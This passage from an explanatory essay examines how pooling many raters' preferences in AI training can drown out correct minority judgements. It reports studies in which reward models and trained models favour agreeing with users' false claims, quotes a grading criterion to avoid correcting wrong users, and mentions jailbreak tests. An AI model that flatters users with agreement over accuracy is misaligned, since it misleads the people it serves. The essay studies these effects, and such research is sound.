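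Mahajan counted a response as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average, which was true of 16.9% of responses on education and 15.3% on trust. These percentages say little by themselves. When scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of them fall below that line however good the summary is. It is more informative to see whose responses they were. Mahajan had sorted the responses into groups with similar content, and a language model had labelled the groups:

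| Topic | Group of responses | Number | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Criticism of how schools adopt technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
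| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Distrust of technology and its oversight | 193 | 88.1% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries mainly left out dissent, and the numbers largely support this. On education, the two groups that opposed AI or criticised technology in schools wrote 22% of the responses but 69% of the excluded ones. On trust, the groups that rejected AI or distrusted its oversight wrote 19% of the responses but 65% of the excluded ones.

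There are exceptions on both sides, however. Half of the responses about transparency and regulation count as excluded, though these hardly sound like dissent. The summary covered sceptics about AI in education as well as it covered people who wanted to integrate AI into schools. It also covered a second group of sceptics well, the 415 people who doubted that AI is trustworthy. The figures for the other groups imply that at most about ten of these 415 people's responses count as excluded.

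The summaries may have included the doubts that fitted the government's questions, which were how to build AI skills and how to make AI trustworthy. Officials can use an answer from someone who doubts that AI is trustworthy, whereas someone who wants no AI at all has rejected the question. But the embeddings may also be misleading, because they can place a sentence close to its opposite when both are about the same topic. The sceptics may therefore have scored well just for using the same vocabulary as the summary.

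Opposition to AI was also the largest of the nine groups on education, with 387 responses. A view with that much support would be hard to overlook in a committee of five, but people in a consultation answer separately and depend on the summary to learn how many others agree with them.

It isn't clear how much of this the models caused. People reviewed the models' output, and Mahajan had no summary written by officials alone to compare it with. Civil servants who have to report on their own government's strategy may also pass over responses that reject it.

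The government also used AI to summarise 32 papers from its expert advisers. Geist points out that it published those papers in full next to the summary, but had not published the public's responses in full. Readers could therefore check only the summary of the experts' papers for omissions.

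## What pooling many raters' preferences does in training

Preference training can also weaken an objection at two steps. First, the reward model turns many raters' choices into one number per answer, called the reward. Then the main model learns to write answers with high rewards. The formulas show how much weight an objection can lose at each step.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Suppose two answers to the same request, A and B, have rewards *a* and *b*. The formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

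e^*a* ÷ (e^*a* + e^*b*),

where e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. The odds in favour of A are therefore e^(*a* − *b*), so only the gap between the rewards matters. A program looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 80% of raters prefer A, the odds are 4 to 1, and the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 4, written ln 4, or about 1.39.

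An 80% majority is realistic. If raters split 80 to 20 on every comparison, two chosen at random would agree 68% of the time, slightly less often than InstructGPT's contractors did.

The formula was designed for raters who share a single taste but apply it a little unreliably. If one rater in five firmly prefers B, the fitted rewards describe someone who likes A better but picks B one time in five. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user". Disagreement can only shrink the gap between the rewards for A and B, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. The gap is zero both when raters with strong preferences split evenly and when raters don't care either way.

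### How a majority's favourite can lose

With only two answers, the fit always favours the one that more raters chose, but with three or more it may not. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters have different preferences, the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to each other answer, averaged over those other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

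*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates the result with five people choosing a colour. With three options, the Borda count amounts to two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third:

| Colour | Two people | Three people | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | first | second | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 |
| Blue | third | first | 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Green | second | third | 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2 |

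If three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, and the other two rank red first, green second and blue third, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their preferences gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although only 40% of them prefer red to blue. The formula gives each colour a single score, and red's score has to be high because everybody prefers red to green, whereas only three people prefer blue to green.

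Without green, blue would win by three to two. So which of two serious answers wins can depend on which poor answers the developers included for comparison. It can also depend on whether people report their preferences honestly. If the three who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, blue would win with 6 points, while green would have 5 and red 4.

Red may be the right choice, since two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. If the three like red almost as much as blue and the other two hate blue, red would leave the group happier overall. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda favours such compromises, and lists dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the risks of pooling.

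### Methods that follow the majority

Real training data may hide this problem. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that usually at most one rater judges each pair of answers. They show that with such data, the fit gives the highest reward to any answer that beats every other in the recorded comparisons. But a single rater may disagree with the group's majority. If one randomly chosen person compared red with blue, the record would contradict the majority 40% of the time.

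Xiao, Shi and colleagues suggest recording only the majority's choice when several raters judge each pair. The fit then follows another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so blue wins. But a three-to-two vote counts as much as a unanimous one, and the recorded data don't show that two people put blue last. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a different remedy, which reweights the comparisons so that the fit respects majorities.

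*Jackpot!* recommends Nash learning, a method that doesn't use rewards. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. If one answer beats every other, as blue does, the model always gives that answer. Sometimes no answer does. Suppose Ana prefers red to blue to green, Bob prefers green to red to blue, and Carla prefers blue to green to red. Two of the three then prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. A model trained with Nash learning would give each colour a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors, whereas a reward model would probably end up favouring one by accident.

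This protects majorities from the quirks of Borda count, but it does very little for minorities. If A and B are the only answers and 51% of raters prefer A, the model always gives A.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a hypothetical company that trains a chatbot to advise college applicants. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

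Suppose 20% of the users are poor and value the information at +10, while the others find it a slight nuisance, at −1. The average value is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = +1.2,

so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to do the most good on average. If the poorer students valued the information at only +1, the average would be −0.6 and the chatbot should leave it out. But the company would see the same comparisons in both cases, with 20% choosing the information and 80% choosing something else. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by their average value if it sees only which of two answers each person prefers.

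Asking people how strongly they feel would help these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How training magnifies a split

In the last stage of training, β stands for the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty. For answers A and B, it implies

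new odds = original odds × e^((*a* − *b*) ÷ β).

The original odds are how much more likely the model was to write A than B before this stage. Suppose they were even and 80% of raters prefer A, so the gap is ln 4. If β is 1, the new odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. If β is 0.5, dividing by it doubles the gap, and the odds become 4², or 16 to 1. If β is 0.1, they become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

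The same calculation for other majorities shows how often the trained model would give A rather than B:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

As β approaches zero, the model comes to produce the majority's preferred response every time, even if the majority is only 51%. Xiao, Li and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences have almost no effect on the model's output, "preference collapse."

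Collapse can also happen when β is 1, if the original model strongly favored one answer. Suppose it was 99 times as likely to write B as A. Even if 80% of raters prefer A, the new odds of A are only 4 to 99, so the model writes A about 4% of the time. A β of about 0.3 would make the two answers equally likely. But on questions where the original model was already equally likely to write either answer, the same β would make it write the answer preferred by 80% of raters about 99% of the time.

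Xiao, Li and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that one of two randomly generated answers was often far more likely than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of one half, ten extra tokens make an answer 1,024 times less likely. The gap between two answers probably overstates the gap between the opinions they express, since a model can word the same opinion in many ways.

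The formula describes the result of training to completion with an accurate reward model. Developers often stop earlier. Reward models also estimate the gaps inaccurately, and Xiao, Li and colleagues note that a β other than 1 may partly correct this. So a low β alone isn't proof that a model has lost minority views.

Magnifying the majority's preference is sometimes good. If 80% of raters recognise the right date for a battle, a model that always gives that date is better than one that gives one in five users a wrong date. But on a question like Piet's, about whether a garden or help for neighbours in arrears should come first, the same magnification hides a real disagreement.

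### The worst case for the average user

Gölz and colleagues study how much pooling could reduce users' average satisfaction. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the average satisfaction the best possible model would give to the average satisfaction the trained model gives. A distortion of 2 means that users could end up, on average, half as satisfied as they would be with the best possible model.

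In their analysis, each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people choose more reliably when the difference is larger. The odds that someone prefers one answer to another are e^(*s* × *d*), where *d* is the difference in that person's satisfaction and *s* measures how sharply people choose. (Their paper calls *s* β, but it has nothing to do with the penalty.)

The comparisons therefore do reflect how strongly users feel, but perhaps not enough. In an example with a hundred possible answers and *s* = 5, a fifth of the users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining users value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The first group picks A over another answer 99% of the time, while the second group, whose preference is weak, picks A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer, although A gives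 the average user 2.5 times as much satisfaction as any other answer.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*s* ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−*s*)) ÷ (1 − e^(−*s*)),

which is about 2.5 when *s* is 5, and close to *s* ÷ 2 when *s* is large. Nash learning achieves this limit. Standard preference training does worse. Without a penalty for leaving the original model, its distortion can reach roughly *s* when *s* is large. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with *s*.

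A simplified version of their proof shows how this could happen. Suppose there are three answers, K, L and M, and *s* is again 5:

| | Satisfaction with K | Satisfaction with L | Satisfaction with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Raters mostly compare responses K and L with a third response, M, which nearly always wins. K wins 3.2% of the time and L wins 3.6%, so L gets the higher reward, even though 71% of raters would choose K over L in a direct comparison. If the original model almost never writes M, training mainly shifts it from K towards L. A 3% minority then gets its favourite response, and the average user's satisfaction is 0.03 instead of 0.19.

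These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how often similar cases occur. But they show that pooling does not consistently favour the majority. What it favours depends on which answers raters compare and on what the original model tends to write.

### Matching the raters' proportions

Xiao, Li and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. The bonus is chosen so that the model's best strategy is to give each answer as often as the rewards imply. If 80% of raters prefer A to B, the model gives A 80% of the time.

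In its pure form, the method worked poorly on real text. Most strings of words are meaningless, and a bonus for variety encourages a model to produce them. One trained model filled an answer with the word "thank". The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the original model, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

This version reduced the mismatch between a model and its rewards, though much of it remained. On the paper's measure, where zero is a perfect match, Llama-2-7B's score fell from 2.23 to 1.57 and OPT-1.3B's from 1.16 to 0.68. But in the Llama experiment, the average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens, and a standard measure of variety fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

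Even a model that exactly matched the split in raters' preferences would be of limited use to most users, who ask a question once. Suppose four out of five raters prefer an answer that uses the weight of dry soil. The model would give one user in five the correct wet weight and the other four the dangerous dry weight. When a question is about values, one answer that describes the disagreement seems better than a random choice between one-sided answers.

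### Rewards that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that a reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. An answer that some raters love and others hate would get a wide range. In one version the model predicts an average and a spread, and in another a probability for each of several possible scores.

Researchers trained reward models on public data from Anthropic, in which raters had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The models were not given the standard used for each pair. In the version that predicts an average and a spread for each answer's score, unseen factors accounted for an estimated 47% of the variation in scores. The figure was 11% when that version was trained on the helpfulness ratings alone, and 23% for the harmlessness ratings alone. The higher figure for the combined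 data reflects the disagreement between the two standards, which the model detected without any information about its source.

A developer can be cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. The researchers tried this on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one for 25% of these requests. The version with several possible scores did so for 32% when the researchers used its average, but for 13% when they used the bottom 1% of its range. This version was slightly less accurate than the ordinary model at recognising helpful answers (66% compared with 68%).

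This repair might help Joan the most of those described here. If one rater in five considers an answer about roof gardens dangerous, the bottom of its range will be low even though the other four like it. But a very cautious setting would also penalise sound answers that a rater wrongly considers dangerous.

Fang and colleagues also point out that multiplying every average and every spread by ten leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the size of the disagreement cannot be determined from comparisons alone. This rescaling doesn't change which answer looks best at the bottom of its range, but it makes the predicted spreads hard to interpret. They prove that the size can be determined if we also know how likely each answer is to pass a low standard of quality and how likely it is to pass a high one. In their experiments, the labels for these two standards came from other reward models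 or from language models acting as judges, which have biases of their own.

### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), sorts raters into groups by their choices and fits a separate reward model to each group. At each training step, it finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the language model in that group's favour. Bakker and colleagues used a similar rule when choosing group statements.

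To show why this might be necessary, they had GPT-4 play raters from two groups with different tastes and fitted a single reward model to all of them. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the smaller group's choices 70% of the time. Accuracy fell to 49% when the other group was twice as large and to 42% when it was ten times as large, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 67% to 72%.

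They then compared the trained models with the original model, using GPT-4 as the judge. By the minority's standards, the model trained for the worst-served group won 60% of its comparisons, while a model trained on the ten-to-one pool won 45%. By the majority's standards, the figures were 57.5% and 55%. The test used only 50 requests, so it is moderate evidence of a gain for the minority, and the majority's smaller gain could easily be chance.

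The method needs enough data from each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that it served a minority poorly until that minority made up about 20% of the raters. Their alternative uses everyone's ratings to learn which features of an answer matter to people, and each group's ratings only to learn how much weight that group gives those features. On film reviews, when the minority made up 1% of raters, the alternative raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69. Perfect knowledge of the minority's preferences would have given 0.81.

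On school mathematics problems, the new method did better when the minority made up 1%, 5% or 10% of raters, but worse at 15% and 20%. The preferences these methods protect were mainly about style in this test. The majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. Style counted for 80% of each group's score and correctness for only 20%, so a wrong solution in the favoured style could outscore a right one in the other style.

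This kind of protection suits people who share preferences across many questions. Joan may agree with the other raters about nearly everything and differ only on the one answer where she checked the soil, so no program would sort her into a separate group. But raters who consistently preferred reassuring answers would form a group, and the method would protect their preference even when reassurance was dangerous.

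According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), some of the links between these methods and voting theory have so far appeared only in preprints and are not settled practice.

### What the raters are for

The formulas don't account for which raters are right. They use only how many people chose each answer and, in some cases, which people tend to choose alike. If the four raters had used the wet weight and the fifth had mistakenly used the dry one, the numbers would be the same.

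A Bradley–Terry fit would give Joan's choice the same weight as each of the other four members' choices, although she is much more reliable on this question. The developers could give her more weight only if they already knew she was more reliable, for instance from questions with known answers.

The right way to pool ratings also depends on why developers collect them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may apply the developers' standards on their behalf, supply evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. Treating an unusual choice as a mistake and averaging it away can make sense when raters are applying the developers' standards, but when they represent the public, it discards the views of the people they speak for.

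The paper recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and handling each differently. For an answer about roof gardens, engineers could check the load while a broad sample of people judged whether the advice was clear and respected different priorities. Four readers who liked the writing would no longer outvote the one who checked the load. Developers would still have to decide how much each judgement counts, which the paper leaves unresolved. Pooling everything into a single rating also sets those weights, but without anyone having chosen them.

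## Whether pooled ratings lose correct minority judgements in practice

The formulas for pooling show how training could discard a correct judgement, but not how often it does. To measure the frequency, researchers would need questions with known answers, several raters' separate choices on each question, and a model trained on the pooled choices. Most studies have only one or two of these. Several also concern questions like Piet's, where the pooled ratings leave out an outvoted rater's view but nobody can show that she was right.

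### Experts and crowd workers

In rating data, the closest equivalent to Joan, who knows something the other members don't, is an expert among ordinary raters. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a public collection of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons, and in those cases there was no single expert view for pooling to lose.

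Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed and the two experts agreed. The crowd workers chose a different winner from the experts in 9.2% of these, or about 265. If a pool had more crowd workers than experts, as it easily could, the experts' choice would lose all of these votes.

It doesn't follow that the experts were right. Jha had no independent check on the answers, and some of the 9.2% may be chance. Suppose experts and crowd workers are interchangeable, and everyone picks the more popular answer 80% of the time. Each pair then agrees on the popular answer with probability 0.64 and on the other with probability 0.04. Among comparisons where both pairs agree internally, they would name opposite winners in

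(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) ÷ (0.64 + 0.04)² = 11%

of cases, without any difference in expertise.

Jha's test of model judges is somewhat better evidence that crowd workers and experts differ. Three open models judged a sample of 2,500 comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the groups were interchangeable, the judges should have favoured neither. A developer who replaces raters with a model may therefore keep the crowd's leanings. A bigger problem with the judges was that swapping the order of the two answers reversed their verdict on 24% to 45% of comparisons.

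The six models ranked in the same order whichever group's ratings Jha used, because most of the disagreements cancelled out in the averages. Jha suspects that the disagreements would still affect a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, but did not train one to test this.

### Raters who like agreement

Raters who prefer pleasing answers can also outvote a knowledgeable rater. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In an early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful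 answers.

Sharma and colleagues' second experiment used questions with known answers. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowd workers, who could not look anything up, compared an answer that corrected the user and explained why with one that agreed persuasively. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The paper lists combining more people's preferences as a possible remedy, but by Condorcet's theorem that helps only where most raters can recognise the truth.

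Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for how training magnifies differences in reward to analyse a bias towards agreement. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing answers all score one point higher than corrections. With a penalty strength of 0.5, the trained model agrees 65% of the time. If corrections scored one point higher instead, it would agree only 3% of the time. If the original model never agreed with the claim, the formula predicts that training would not make it agree.

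A majority that mildly prefers agreement does not guarantee such a tilt. In their analysis of weak training, its direction depends on the average logarithm of the odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Say raters prefer the agreeing answer by 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but reject it by 99 to 1 in the tenth. The average is

(9 × ln 1.5 − ln 99) ÷ 10 ≈ −0.09,

so the rewards slightly favour correction. One answer that nearly everybody recognises as bad can outweigh nine that most people let pass.

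Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user, using questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of many answers from a model made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

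Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, however. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a model grade both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They did this for samples from three sets of human ratings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more than its rival, minus the percentage in which it agreed less:

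| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall tilt towards agreement was weak, and in Anthropic's data it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Its voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, such as those a user might make in an unfair account of a quarrel. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people who rate answers to their own questions would reward agreement more because they share the mistaken belief, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

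A weak average is compatible with the tilt on 30–40% of questions, since those questions all pressure the model to agree with something false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the ratings but did not train a model on them, so it is unknown how the Chatbot Arena result would affect a model's answers.

Raters may also reward style. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 rated answers from PRISM, a dataset with participants from many countries. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities people said they wanted, such as being factual. Those text measures are crude, however, and people who prioritised a quality did favour models that other participants thought strong on it. This makes it more plausible that Joan's fellow raters would choose the better-written answer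 over the one with the right weight, but nobody checked whether the longer answers in PRISM were less accurate.

### Labels that a majority vote drops

Some developers discard minority judgements before training by keeping only the label that most raters chose. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied the HateXplain dataset, in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters disagreed on nearly half of the posts used for training. For 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, all three raters called the post either hateful or offensive and disagreed only about which.

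Raters also highlighted the words behind their decision, and in 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped by at least half. These raters seem to have read the post alike but disagreed about where offence turns into hatred. No test can settle that question, so the minority labels lost here are mostly preferences. Carelessness probably does not explain most of the disputes, though with only three raters per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not rule out that some dissenters had made mistakes.

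Three small classifiers were trained on the posts. The first learned the majority label, and the second learned the proportion of raters who chose each label. The third had a separate predictor for each of 106 raters and averaged their predictions. All three were right on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed on and 55–58% of the disputed ones.

They conclude that changes to training cannot repair the labels. But the classifiers appear to be scored against the majority's label, so one that reproduced a dissenter's judgement would count as wrong. Their agreement with minority raters is more informative. The first classifier matched a minority rater on 29% of the disputed posts, and the other two on 31%. Keeping everyone's labels barely increased this agreement, perhaps because averaging the predictors pooled the raters again, but it did lower the classifier's confidence. When the first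 classifier was wrong on a post disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for the third.

A majority vote also removes mistaken labels. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 123 people judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in each of 350 conversations. They fitted a short set of rules to each person's judgements, then compared these with rules fitted to labels from safety experts. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the instructions were unclear on that point.

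Raters' judgements also differed by demographic group. College-educated raters considered it unsafe for a chatbot to suggest tea for a cough, whereas raters with less education did not. The question is partly medical, so one group may have been right, but the study did not investigate which. Most of the demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding those rules to the majority's. This would preserve the objections, but also any mistakes behind them, because the added rules can only make a reply count as unsafe.

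Two further studies concern representation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven older reward models matched the survey opinions of some demographic groups consistently better than those of others. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had 20 Malaysians judge which of three answers to each of 107 questions were acceptable, with three people judging each question. On 79% of the questions, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing one winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted.

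That percentage is less striking than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won a majority on about 80% of questions. Still, Chua and colleagues give an example in which the discarded answer could be accurate. Malaysia's independence can mean the independence of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. A model trained to give only the more popular date would leave out the other, but an answer that explained both would avoid this loss.

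### Whether dissenting raters mean it

A defender of pooling can reply that much of this disagreement is noise. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe a rater who saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two equivalent requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and gave one 100 and the other 0. Across pairs of equivalent requests, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

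Such inconsistency did not cancel out in the harm ratings, as ordinary noise largely would in a big enough pool. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests as 13 points more harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Raters with unstable answers had made the pool more lenient. So some of the majority's ratings, like a lone dissenter's, may not reflect what the raters actually think.

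This does not show that the consistent raters were right. A rater who gives almost every request 95 out of 100 will look consistent and severe, even if they read carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues had no independent measure of harm, and they leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### When no answer expresses the minority view

Raters can only choose among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick their favourite of four answers to everyday requests, three of them chosen to differ in the values they expressed. People differed over whether they preferred traditional and religious answers or secular ones, and over whether they wanted an emphasis on security or self-expression. When 21 language models answered the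 same requests in English, nearly all leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

Developers usually create the answers that raters compare by running a model several times. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets made this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included one that emphasised security. A rater who wanted either would usually have had to choose something else, and that choice would be recorded as a preference. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. In tests with a model in place of human raters, training on these sets could teach all of these preferences, whereas training on the usual sets had barely worked.

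The Community Alignment dataset was built with this method. This may partly explain why its raters showed so little tilt towards agreement, although they also came from a wider range of countries.

The experiment is about values, but the same thing could happen with facts. If all four answers about roof gardens use the weight of dry soil, Joan can't vote for one that uses the wet weight. Asking for answers with diverse values would not necessarily produce one. A comment box might help her more. Raters in Community Alignment explained their choice for 44% of the comparisons.

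### How much current models depend on ratings

Developers now use pooled ratings alongside checks against known solutions and grading by written criteria. According to Sharma and colleagues, the reward model for Claude 2 already combined human judgements of helpfulness with a model's judgements of harmlessness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human ratings may become less important, but argue that these ratings remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They give no figures, and the developers' published accounts considered here don't include the share of human ratings in the training data.

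The risk of losing a correct minority judgement is greatest when no program can check the answer, as with advice, summaries and judgements of harm. It is also hardest to show that a dissenting rater was correct in these cases.

Written criteria can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write criteria for 20 values they had selected as likely to reward agreement. The grader's criteria for "social harmony" included an instruction to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each set of criteria and, for comparison, on criteria that favoured the opposite value. On average, models trained on the selected values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The difference is small even though the values were selected to produce one, and 20 randomly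 chosen values had mixed effects. A developer can also read a bad criterion and delete it, which is much harder to do with a preference spread over thousands of ratings.

None of these studies follows a correct minority judgement from the raters, through training, to a wrong answer from the finished model. That this happens is an inference from the fact that raters sometimes prefer falsehoods, reward models sometimes score falsehoods higher, and training makes the model produce more of whatever scores higher. Community Alignment would allow a more direct test, because at least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could check the answers to the factual prompts and find the prompts where most raters chose a wrong answer over a right one. They could then train one model on the majority's choices and another on the correct answers, and compare how often each gets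 similar questions wrong.

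## Whether correct dissent can be told from error

A group would give way to an objector it could recognise as correct. When it can't tell whether an objector is correct, it usually does better to follow the majority, because most dissenters are mistaken. Any rule for overturning majorities therefore has to correct more wrong decisions than it causes.

### Reversing every split vote

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, had three models from different developers (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) debate 1,754 questions from six public tests covering science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised twice. The final vote was 2–1 on 686 questions, and the dissenting model was right on 175 of them (25.5%). The rate ranged from 14% on a test of pronouns to 47% on one of the common-sense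 tests.

Siding with the lone agent every time would have gained 175 right answers. He and colleagues count the other 511 splits as losses, for a net loss of 336 answers, or 19 percentage points. This probably overstates the damage, because both sides can be wrong on a multiple-choice question, and overruling the majority then loses no right answer. Their accuracy figures imply that no agent ended up with the right answer on about 275 of the 1,754 questions. Even if all of those were split votes, siding with the lone agent every time would have lost about 236 right answers to gain 175.

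By the paper's count, a lone agent was right 175 times and wrong 511 times, odds of roughly 1 to 3. A signal is therefore worth acting on only if it appears at least three times as often with correct dissenters as with mistaken ones.

### Signals in the debate record

Minority Sentinel uses 22 such signals from the record of the debate. Ten describe how the agents behaved, including whether the lone agent kept its answer throughout, whether each side introduced new arguments, and how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning. Four describe the votes, including how many different answers there were at the start. The other eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate and assesses the arguments without being given the right answer. For example, it scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5 and notes whether the lone agent found an error.

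A classifier made up of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors left by earlier ones, then estimates the probability that the lone agent is right. The researchers trained it on splits with known answers and tested it only on new splits. The system reverses the vote if the probability exceeds a threshold. For each of the six tests, the researchers picked the threshold with the largest net gain among those that preserved at least 95% of the majority's correct decisions.

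They compared this with asking GPT-4o to read the whole debate and give a ruling:

| Method | Lone agent right | Lone agent wrong | Share of reversals that were right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse every split | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |

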